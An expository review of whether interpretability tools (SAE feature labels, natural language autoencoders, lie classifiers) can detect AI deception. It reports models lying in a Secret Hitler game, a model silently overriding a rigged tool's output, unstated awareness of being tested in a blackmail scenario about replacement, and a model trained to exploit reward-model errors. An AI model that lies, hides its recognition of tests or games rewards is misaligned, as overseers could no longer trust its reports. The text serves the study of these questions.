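The Bible and rupee explanations both began with an unexpected label in a list. Someone checking whether a model is lying, by contrast, already knows which labels to look for. If no feature labelled "deception" fires, they may conclude that the model is being honest. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested that inference in *The Secret Agenda*, using models they knew were lying.

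### A game that rewards lying

The team adapted the party game Secret Hitler. Three of the five players are Liberals, one is a Fascist, and the model is the Fascist Leader, whose side wins if the others elect it president. Every run starts with the same ready-made transcript of five rounds in the prompt. In the sixth round, two players demand that the model say which party it belongs to, and an honest answer would probably lose it the game. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but they also state that nobody can check and that the next president can pardon offenders.

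All 38 models lied at least once. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 lied in every trial, and Grok 3 lied in 2 of 10. The rates are rough because models got between 2 and 30 trials each and the team lost some records when a hosting service closed. Precise rates matter little here, since the aim was to collect clear lies to inspect.

The prompt opens by telling the model to play "ruthlessly to win", so DeLeeuw and colleagues accept that they can't say whether models lie of their own accord. The instruction also makes these lies resemble bluffs in poker, which most people wouldn't call dishonest. A feature that responds to dishonesty in ordinary text might not respond to a bluff.

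### Four silent features and one that fired

For Google's Gemma, the team searched the labels of an SAE with about 16,000 features for words like "deception" and "falsehood". They then checked whether the features they had found fired during the lies:

| Feature | Label | During the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 14971 | "deception and betrayal" | Mostly silent |
| 6442 | "deception and manipulation" | Mostly silent |
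| 1741 | "falsehoods in political speech" | Mostly silent |
| 10248 | "misinformation in news contexts" | Mostly silent |
| 5665 | "secrecy in interactions" | Fired reliably |

The first four features also did not activate on some transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its insider trading. But in that case Gemma was only reading another model's lies.

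The paper does not give the number of lies examined or the share of them on which each feature fired. An appendix lists features 14971 and 1741 among those "consistently flagged", which may only mean that the keyword search kept finding them. If it means that they fired, the appendix contradicts the main text.

It is also unclear which tokens the team looked at, which affects how to interpret the features' inactivity. The game's subtitle and rules both include the word "deception". If the team included the prompt, a feature that responds to talk of deception should have fired whether or not the model lied. If they looked only at the model's speech, the feature may have had nothing to respond to, since a sentence like "I am a Liberal" doesn't mention deception.

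The game's subject matter is a simpler explanation than the lie for why the secrecy feature fires. The game is called Secret Agenda, its roles are hidden, and the players keep accusing one another of hidden alliances. The feature would probably fire just as reliably for a model playing an honest Liberal, but the team does not report testing this.

### Silence as honesty, firing as deceit

How much a silent feature should reassure anyone depends on how often it fires on lies. Let s be the share of lies on which it fires and f the share of honest answers on which it fires. If the model lies in 20% of its answers, then

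chance of a lie, given silence = 0.2(1 − s) / [0.2(1 − s) + 0.8(1 − f)]

The table applies this to three invented features. The last column uses the same formula with s and f in place of 1 − s and 1 − f.

| Invented feature | s | f | Chance of a lie if silent | Chance of a lie if it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches most lies | 0.90 | 0.02 | 2.5% | 92% |
| Misses most lies | 0.10 | 0.02 | 19% | 56% |
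| Responds to talk of deceit | 0.30 | 0.30 | 20% | 20% |

A feature that misses most lies is almost useless for ruling out a lie, since the chance of one falls only from 20% to 19% when the feature is inactive. The share of lies on which a feature fires, s, can't be determined from its label. Measuring it requires a set of known lies, so the Secret Agenda test is worth doing even in a rough form.

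The last row shows the opposite mistake of treating the feature's firing as evidence that the model is lying. A feature that responds to the subject of deceit will also fire when a model honestly summarises a fraud trial or warns a user about a phishing email. An investigator who already suspects the model could easily take that as confirmation.

The label may be accurate in both cases. "Deception and betrayal" may fairly describe the subject of the feature's top-activating examples, but the reader mistakes it for a description of what the model is doing. A reader who has only the list of features is misinformed, while one who can see in the transcript that the model is the Fascist Leader, and still calls its speech honest because the deception features are inactive, is anchored by the labels.

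### Steering more than 100 features

The team also tried to stop the lying by steering. They used a Goodfire dashboard to hand-pick more than 100 features of Llama 3.3 70B, including those with labels about deception, lying and scheming. In a version of the game with Snails and Slugs instead of political parties, they set features as low as −1 and as high as +1. Llama still lied, claiming to be a Snail. It did so at both extremes of the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods".

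DeLeeuw and colleagues don't say how many times they tested each feature. If they tested each one only once at −1, a feature that halved the rate of lying would have had a 50% chance of going unnoticed. But if ten features had that effect, the chance of seeing no honest answer from any of them would have been 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The result is therefore fair evidence that few of these features control the lie, but weak evidence about any particular feature.

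An appendix lists three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once sometimes stopped the lying, but it also badly damaged the coherence of the answers.
- Maximising "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty admissions that read like public apologies.
- Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it otherwise answered honestly.

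Nobody looking for a feature that controls honesty would have picked one about articles and linking words, because its label doesn't mention this effect. Similarly, the label of the Pythia feature for function words doesn't mention that the feature promotes "her" and "she".

The dashboard itself worked, since Llama stopped mentioning bananas when the team suppressed "Bananas and banana-related concepts". But that test is easier than stopping a lie, because the model only has to avoid a topic. The equivalent test for a deception feature would be whether Llama stops talking about deception, and it can lie by saying "I am a Snail" without mentioning deception. The contrast shows that steering a topic is easier than steering an act, but not that Goodfire's labels are worse for deception than for bananas.

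### Comparing activations without the labels

In a separate test, the team ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts that tempted a 70B Llama model to trade on inside information, and sorted its responses by whether it made the trade, found the trade without making it, or refused. Most responses were refusals. They looked for the features whose average activation differed most between the trades and the refusals, using one SAE for a 70B model and another for an 8B model. The two groups separated fairly clearly in plots of the activations from both SAEs.

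The features that best separated the decisions in the 8B model had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". An investigator searching for "deception" would have missed them. But such labels would also be expected if the comparison had picked up the wording of a trade order. The paper describes only the 70B model's responses, so the 8B model's activations seem to have separated decisions that the 8B model had not made. If so, much of the difference must lie in the text.

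Making an illegal trade also differs from lying about it, so this test can't show that unlabelled activations succeed where the deception labels failed. The team used the same 149 prompts to find the features with the largest differences and to display them. About 65 of 65,000 features would pass a one-in-a-thousand test by chance, so the comparison needs new prompts.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, ran a stricter test with classifiers trained to separate lies from honest answers. On Gemma 2 27B, classifiers that used SAE activations did about as well as those that used the model's full internal state. But classifiers that did well on one kind of lie often did not do well on another. The scores below are for classifiers that used the internal state of another model, Mistral Small. Each score is the chance that a classifier ranks a lie as more likely to be a lie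 than an honest answer, so guessing would score 0.50.

| Kind of lie | Classifier trained on other data | Classifier trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, such as being human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.95 |

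A score of 0.13 means that the classifier ranked the honest answer as the likelier lie 87% of the time. The classifiers in the last column had an advantage, because they read the model's state after someone had asked it whether its last response was deceptive. Even so, the table suggests that the model contains information about lying, but in different forms for different lies. If so, "deception", in the sense an investigator wants, would not be an accurate label for any single feature.

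### Why the features might have stayed silent

Poor labels are one explanation. The feature labelled "deception and manipulation" might respond only to a certain kind of crime story, for example. Two of the other labels, even if correct, are too narrow for the game, because a player who falsely claims to be a Liberal isn't spreading misinformation in the news.

The dictionary might also lack a feature for lying. Gemma's SAE had only about 16,000 features, and a larger SAE might include one for lying. Goodfire's public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B covers only layer 50, so it could miss a process that happens in another layer.

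A third possibility is that models use different internal mechanisms to describe deception and to practise it. To write "I am a Snail", Llama has to use its role and its goal to produce a sentence that serves the goal. It may not need the concept of deception, just as a person can lie without thinking of the word "deception".

Two simple checks would help to choose between these explanations. If the "deception and betrayal" feature fires on a news story about a swindler, its label is probably sound, and something else must explain why it didn't fire when the model lied. The experimenter could also give the same model the Snail role in one run and the Slug Leader role in another. It would probably say "I am a Snail" both times, which would be true in the first run and a lie in the second, and any feature that differed between the runs might represent either the lie or the role. The third explanation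 seems the most likely for the general labels, since it also accounts for the bananas, but the study doesn't rule out the others.

DeLeeuw and colleagues add that the features important for lying may also be essential for playing the game. Some of the steering that reduced Llama to repeating phrases like "I am" might have disabled lying along with everything else. They had no computing budget, call their results preliminary, and warn that the findings may not hold for other SAEs.

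Researchers can also avoid labels by choosing features for their effects. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) does this with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what a layer computes. It describes steering features while a model either revealed or withheld a secret key, then keeping the 112 that reversed the outcome. The name "deception feature" is then based on behaviour, but only on one behaviour, and some reversals could be accidental.

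### Suppressing "deception" and claims of consciousness

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) use deception labels in a more surprising way in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*. They told models to focus on the act of focusing and to keep feeding their output back in, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models reported an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. In control trials they almost never did, except for Claude 4 Opus, which reported one every time it was asked the question without a preceding prompt.

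Such reports could be roleplay. To test this, the team steered features of Llama 3.3 70B with labels about deception and roleplay, then asked the model whether it was conscious at that moment. In each trial they picked two to four features at random and either suppressed them, with values between −0.6 and −0.4, or amplified them, with values between +0.4 and +0.6. The model's answer was yes in 96% of the 50 trials with suppressed features and 16% of the 50 with amplified features.

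Berg and colleagues argue that if the models' claims of experience were roleplay, amplifying the roleplay features should have produced more such claims. Taken at face value, the result implies that models "may be roleplaying their denials of experience". The team does not claim that the models are conscious, but even the narrower conclusion depends on the labels, because someone who knew these features only by number would have no reason to connect the result with honesty.

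### How far the checks support the labels

Unlike many users of labels, Berg and colleagues tested theirs by steering the same features on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. A judge model rated 44% of answers truthful with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified, and suppression scored higher in 28 of 29 categories. This is good evidence that the features affect more than what the model says about consciousness.

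The result better supports the claim that amplification reduces truthfulness than the claim that suppression increases it. The team compares suppression with amplification but doesn't report how suppression compares with the unsteered model. If the unsteered model were also truthful 44% of the time, amplification would have made it less truthful and suppression would have done nothing. The argument about consciousness relies on suppression making the model more honest.

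They also checked whether suppression merely weakens habits that the model learned in safety training. On violent, sexual, toxic, political and self-harm prompts, the average harmfulness rating under suppression was between 1.00 and 1.35 on a five-point scale. Each topic had only 20 trials, and a model could lose one trained habit while keeping the others, but the result is evidence against a general weakening of those habits.

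The remaining check is harder to interpret, because Llama never reported an experience after the control prompts, whether the features were suppressed or amplified. This suggests that suppression doesn't just make it say yes. But if its ordinary denials were lies that these features sustain, suppressing the features should have led to some claims of experience after the control prompts too. The result fits better with the self-referential prompt creating something new, which might be a state to report or a style of writing.

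One of the features is labelled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". Taken literally, the label implies that amplifying the feature should make Llama hide that it is a machine. Instead, it made Llama less likely to claim consciousness. Llama's denial of consciousness could itself be the roleplay, which would fit the label, or the label may not describe how the feature affects the output. The experiment alone can't show which explanation is right, and a reader who never considers the second is anchored by the label.

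The second option has a precedent. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B whose top-activating examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of answers about its identity. Amplifying the feature strongly enough reduced that to zero. At a lower setting, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher instead of giving disclaimers, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent.

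Something similar could have happened in Llama. Suppressing the features produced short, meditative answers, such as "I am here. Now.", and amplifying them produced explanations that it was a program. The features might switch Llama between two styles that happen to give opposite answers. That would explain the consciousness result, but it would not so easily explain the TruthfulQA result.

Steering unrelated features by the same amount would help to settle this, but Berg and colleagues don't report doing so. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that even random directions can noticeably reduce the variety of a model's vocabulary, so steering can affect the output even without a relevant label. However, all six features shown in detail pushed Llama the same way. Six independent features would do that by chance only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶), though features with such similar labels may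 not be independent.

### Looking for the lie directly

Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, looked for signs of lying without using feature labels. They used questions with known answers to train classifiers to tell from a model's internal state whether the true answer was yes, even when the model said otherwise. Some questions were about knowledge that models tend to deny having, such as how to make illegal drugs. In some runs, the instructions forced the model to say yes or no regardless of the truth.

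They then asked Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models about 50 questions on whether they were sentient. Llama 3.1 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.22, and the classifier's estimate was 0.20. For the same questions about humans, the figures were 0.96 and 0.98. The classifier detected apparent lies when models denied knowing about fraud and hacking, so its agreement with the denials of sentience is some evidence that those denials were not lies.

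Kaiser and Enderby also tried a self-referential prompt like the one in the earlier study. It partly replicated the effect, raising Llama's probability of "yes" from 0.22 to 0.45, but the classifier's estimate moved only to 0.22. A few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states, generally accounted for most of the rise in "yes" answers. The prompt also lowered the probability Llama gave to humans being sentient from 0.96 to 0.62, so some of the shift may reflect confusion.

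These results count against the view that the models are lying when they deny being conscious, but they don't refute it. Two of the three types of classifier largely followed whatever the model had been told to answer, so the conclusion depends mostly on the third. Moustafa and colleagues' results also show how badly a lie detector can do on a kind of lie it wasn't trained on, and nobody has a set of known lies about sentience to train one on. Kaiser and Enderby suggest that both studies could be right if steering changes what the model believes about itself rather than stopping it from lying.

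The two steering studies are also hard to reconcile. Both steered Llama 3.3 70B with a Goodfire feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", presumably the same one, although different features can share a label. In one study, suppressing the feature was supposed to make the model more honest about consciousness, but in the game, Llama still lied about being a Snail with the feature suppressed. Different steering strengths might explain this, since the game used −1 and the other study stayed within ±0.6, which it describes as the most stable range. Or the feature might affect sincerity in conversation but not a bluff that the prompt has asked for.

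Running the game at −0.6, with enough trials to detect a partial effect, would remove one of those differences. Kaiser and Enderby propose a more direct test, which is to check their classifier's output while the features are being steered. If suppressing the features changed Llama's answer from no to yes while the classifier indicated yes throughout, the "deception" label would be justified. If the classifier's output changed along with the answer, suppression would have altered the belief, or at least whatever the classifier measures.

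## The audit of Claude Opus 4.6: longer machine-written descriptions and independent checks

Anthropic's researchers audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in early 2026, which gave them a good opportunity to compare machine-written descriptions with independent evidence. The model's system card lists SAE features among the tools they tried. They also had a newer tool that writes a new paragraph each time someone uses it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how this tool works and describes several cases from the audit.

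### From internal state to paragraph and back

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both adapted from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes the model's internal state at one token, meaning the whole list of numbers h in one layer, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the list. Its attempt is ĥ, and training rewards the verbalizer when ĥ is close to h. The usual score is

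variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average internal state. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To make it readable, they had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets and imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained the verbalizer to imitate these guesses, then penalised it during the main training for drifting too far from their style.

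Unlike a feature's label, which has to cover every firing, an NLA description covers a single moment. If a model uses the same neuron for Colorado and for tornadoes, a description can mention whichever is relevant to the passage. We can judge a description by the share of its claims that are true, but not by label precision or recall, because there is no set of firings to compare it with.

A paragraph contains many more claims than a four-word label, and a reader who recognises two true ones may trust the rest. The reader can easily check claims about the text against the text itself, but needs other evidence for claims about what the model was thinking.

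### A reply in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that got a Russian reply mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before the model reached that word, and the model still replied in Russian when the team changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each involving a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model switched to it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

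The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The auditors suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

Finding these examples in the training data is good evidence for the suspected source, because the data don't depend on the NLA and might well have contained no such examples. Retraining the model without them would test more directly whether they caused the problem. The evidence that the model had a belief about the user is weaker. A model trained on these examples might just be preparing to write Russian, and counting how often the descriptions mention "Russian" can't distinguish that from a belief about the user.

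### A rigged calculator

In another case, a user posed an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked the model to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Other models do this too. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) calls this behavior "silent tool-output override".

The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later relied on that answer instead of the tool's. The auditors checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an answer, and the result was consistent with the descriptions. A feature labelled "ends in 91", already active on the question, contributed more to the answer than one labelled "ends in 92" on the tool's output.

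The graph also depends on labels, and the case study doesn't report a test of these two labels. But "ends in 91" is much easier to check than "deception". Anyone with access to the model could give it sums with answers like 291 and 219 and see which make the feature fire. A wrong label would change what the reader concludes from the feature's estimated contribution, but not the estimate itself.

The graph supports only part of the descriptions. Some descriptions for the token where the model gave its answer mentioned deception, but those for earlier tokens did not. The auditors therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. Their conclusion seems reasonable, but the graph can't confirm it. Auditors who already suspected the model of dishonesty could have cited the same descriptions as proof.

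The auditors might have thought of these causes anyway. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviours to two older models, Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, and asked each for its five best guesses at the cause. Each model's first guess was the precomputed answer in all ten of its attempts. The faulty translations were among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by Opus 4.1 and six of ten by Opus 4.5. The team knew the answers when it wrote the summaries, which may have helped the models. Still, three of its four members also worked on the NLA paper, so they had little reason to play down the tool's usefulness.

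### Editing a description to change the answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description generated at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's internal state. About half the time, the model then ended the next line with "mouse" or "house".

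The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have promoted that word. In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt said even numbers would be rewarded. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the internal state affects the choice but argue that the state could equally represent the instructions. The experiments show that rewording the description can steer the model through the reconstructor, but this might work even if much of the original description was wrong.

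### Signs that the model suspected a test

One of Anthropic's safety tests puts a model in a fictional company, where it learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its internal state included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

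To measure how often this happened, the team took 50 random tokens from each response and had a grader read their descriptions. A transcript counted as showing awareness if even one description suggested awareness of a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, by this measure, the model showed awareness in 16% of runs of a test of destructive coding, although it never said so in writing. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

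Counting a transcript on the strength of one token in 50 makes rare events look common. If a share p of descriptions wrongly suggest a test, and the errors are independent, the share of transcripts flagged is

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

False alarms could explain the 16% only if they were much more common on text that resembles a test. One false alarm per 290 descriptions would be enough to produce the 16%, but the real conversations went through the same procedure, and their rate of under 1% implies fewer than one false alarm per 5,000 descriptions.

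Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so the team checked whether the measure varied as expected. It was higher on most tests than on real use. It rose when they steered the model towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered it away. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

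Šekrst and Geld argue that these checks show only that something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, and that it could be responding to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting. Some descriptions fit that view, since the grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness. A model might recognise the format of a coding problem without suspecting that anyone is watching its behaviour, just as a "deception" feature might respond to the topic of deceit and not to lying. The quotation from the blackmail test is harder to explain this way. The results make it likely that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a test without saying so, but they don't show how often it believed it was in one.

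A description that doesn't mention a test is even weaker evidence. In the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model stated it in writing. Even the descriptions for tokens right next to a written statement of that awareness didn't mention a test. If no description mentions a test, an auditor can't conclude that the model took the scenario to be real.

### How many of the claims are true

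Descriptions often invent details. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Zhang and Turner (2026) report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that, for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about people or other named things and 24% of claims about specific details.

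The NLAs that Anthropic released for open models invent even more. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model compare each claim with the text. A judge that saw only the description also had to pick the text's real continuation from ten options:

| Model described | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | Continuations identified |
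|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

Descriptions can be mostly false and still useful because the false claims tend to stay close to the subject. One text said that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but suggested three wrong names. Such a description is enough to pick out the right continuation, and often enough for the reconstructor too, but it would badly mislead a reader who wanted to know the name.

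Training doesn't reliably reduce the rate of false claims. The rate stayed roughly flat as the Claude NLAs improved at reconstruction, and it rose when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B that started from deliberately false descriptions. It explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal NLA, although only 0.7% of its claims were true. For the normal NLA, 7.6% of claims were true, down from 21% before the main training.

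One likely reason is that both NLAs usually quoted the last token of the text correctly, and reconstruction depends mostly on the passage about that token. Qwen2.5 7B is a small, dated model, so the exact figures may not apply to Claude. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims than either of these NLAs while explaining less of the variance (61%). A high reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that a description is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) judges each claim separately, which is closer to what a reader needs.

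A different reward may reduce unsupported claims. Lek and colleagues rewarded descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible internal states, not just for helping to reproduce one. For Gemma 3 12B, most claims were still unsupported, but the share was 60.8%, compared with 77.8% in their own run of the original method.

Anthropic advises users to read descriptions for their themes and not to rely on individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, which were more likely to be true in their tests. They recommend confirming a finding with an independent method.

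The last piece of advice is the most important. About a third of the claims about themes were wrong, and recurrence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same verbalizer wrote all the descriptions from similar internal states and can repeat its errors. The team tested this advice only on claims about the text. Auditors mostly want to know what the model was thinking, and nobody has measured how often claims about that are true.

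### When the reader is an AI agent

Anthropic also tested whether an AI agent could use the descriptions to investigate a model. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The Haiku model's odd habits included putting chocolate in recipes. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 such errors. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model had learned that its habits exploited documented errors.

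Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAE labels pointed to individual habits, such as including chocolate in recipes, but not to the idea that connected them.

This is a clear advantage, but it may come partly from what the verbalizer had already learned. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its training already covered the fictional paper. Given a state about chocolate in a recipe, it could have produced "known reward model biases" from that training rather than from the state. The agent would still reach the right answer, but the description would be weaker evidence of what the model was representing at that moment. The win rates also don't show how many failures happened because an agent followed a wrong description.

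Later studies got similar results with models trained to hide a secret word. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to twelve such models, and the descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of tokens. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied an NLA to the difference in activations between each altered model and its original, and recovered the word for most models.

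A secret word is relatively easy to notice in a description because it is out of place there. The cause of an ordinary mistake is harder to pick out because it is usually something in the prompt, and the descriptions also mention many other things from the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues tested agents on mistakes of this kind. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one response.

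The agents read a transcript and predicted whether a proposed change to the prompt would affect the behaviour. Some could also request NLA descriptions, or Neuronpedia's labels for the most active SAE features, at tokens of their choice. The scores below are the chance that an agent ranked a change that mattered above one that didn't (0.50 is guessing):

| Agent | Transcript only | With NLA descriptions | With SAE labels |
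|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

This experiment is close to the missing one on dashboard readers, but it tested AI agents instead of people. The extra text helped none of the agents and made Gemini perform considerably worse.

The descriptions influenced Opus 4.8, even though its overall score hardly changed. They changed its answer on 16% of the claims where the edit mattered and 10% of those where it didn't, mostly to "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the first group and rose from 74% to 81% on the second, possibly because the descriptions rarely state causes. An agent that looks for a cause and doesn't find one may conclude that there isn't one. Of 479 cases in which the edit mattered, only three included a description that said so.

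In one case, Gemma had to call a tool for the streaming site Twitch and chose the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool, and changing that default stopped Gemma from choosing it. An agent with only the transcript estimated a 56% chance that the change would matter. Another agent read descriptions that repeatedly mentioned famous streamers, a group that includes xQc, and estimated 32%.

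The second agent had the decisive evidence in the transcript but gave more weight to a plausible story. Following Anthropic's advice on reading descriptions might not have helped, because the misleading claim was a recurring theme. This is one example, which Karvonen and colleagues chose as an illustration. They also describe a case in which the descriptions moved an agent's estimate from 25% to 72%, which was closer to the truth.

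Lek and colleagues' scoring method makes wrong descriptions seem to do more harm than right ones do good. Their judge read a description and answered a question with two options. The description was either the right one or one from a similar text with the opposite answer. Late in training, the right description raised the judge's logarithmic score by 0.31 to 0.49, and the wrong one lowered it by 0.91 to 1.86. A judge that always gives 80% to the answer its description supports would gain ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 when the description is right and lose ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 when it is wrong, although it relies on both equally.

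That judge never saw the original text, so it was misinformed but not anchored. Giving readers, human or AI, the right transcript with a description taken from a different one would test for anchoring. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will treat fluent descriptions as a model's testimony, and the absence of an incriminating description as proof of innocence. That is plausible, but the experiments on NLAs described here used AI readers, so they can't show how strongly people would react.
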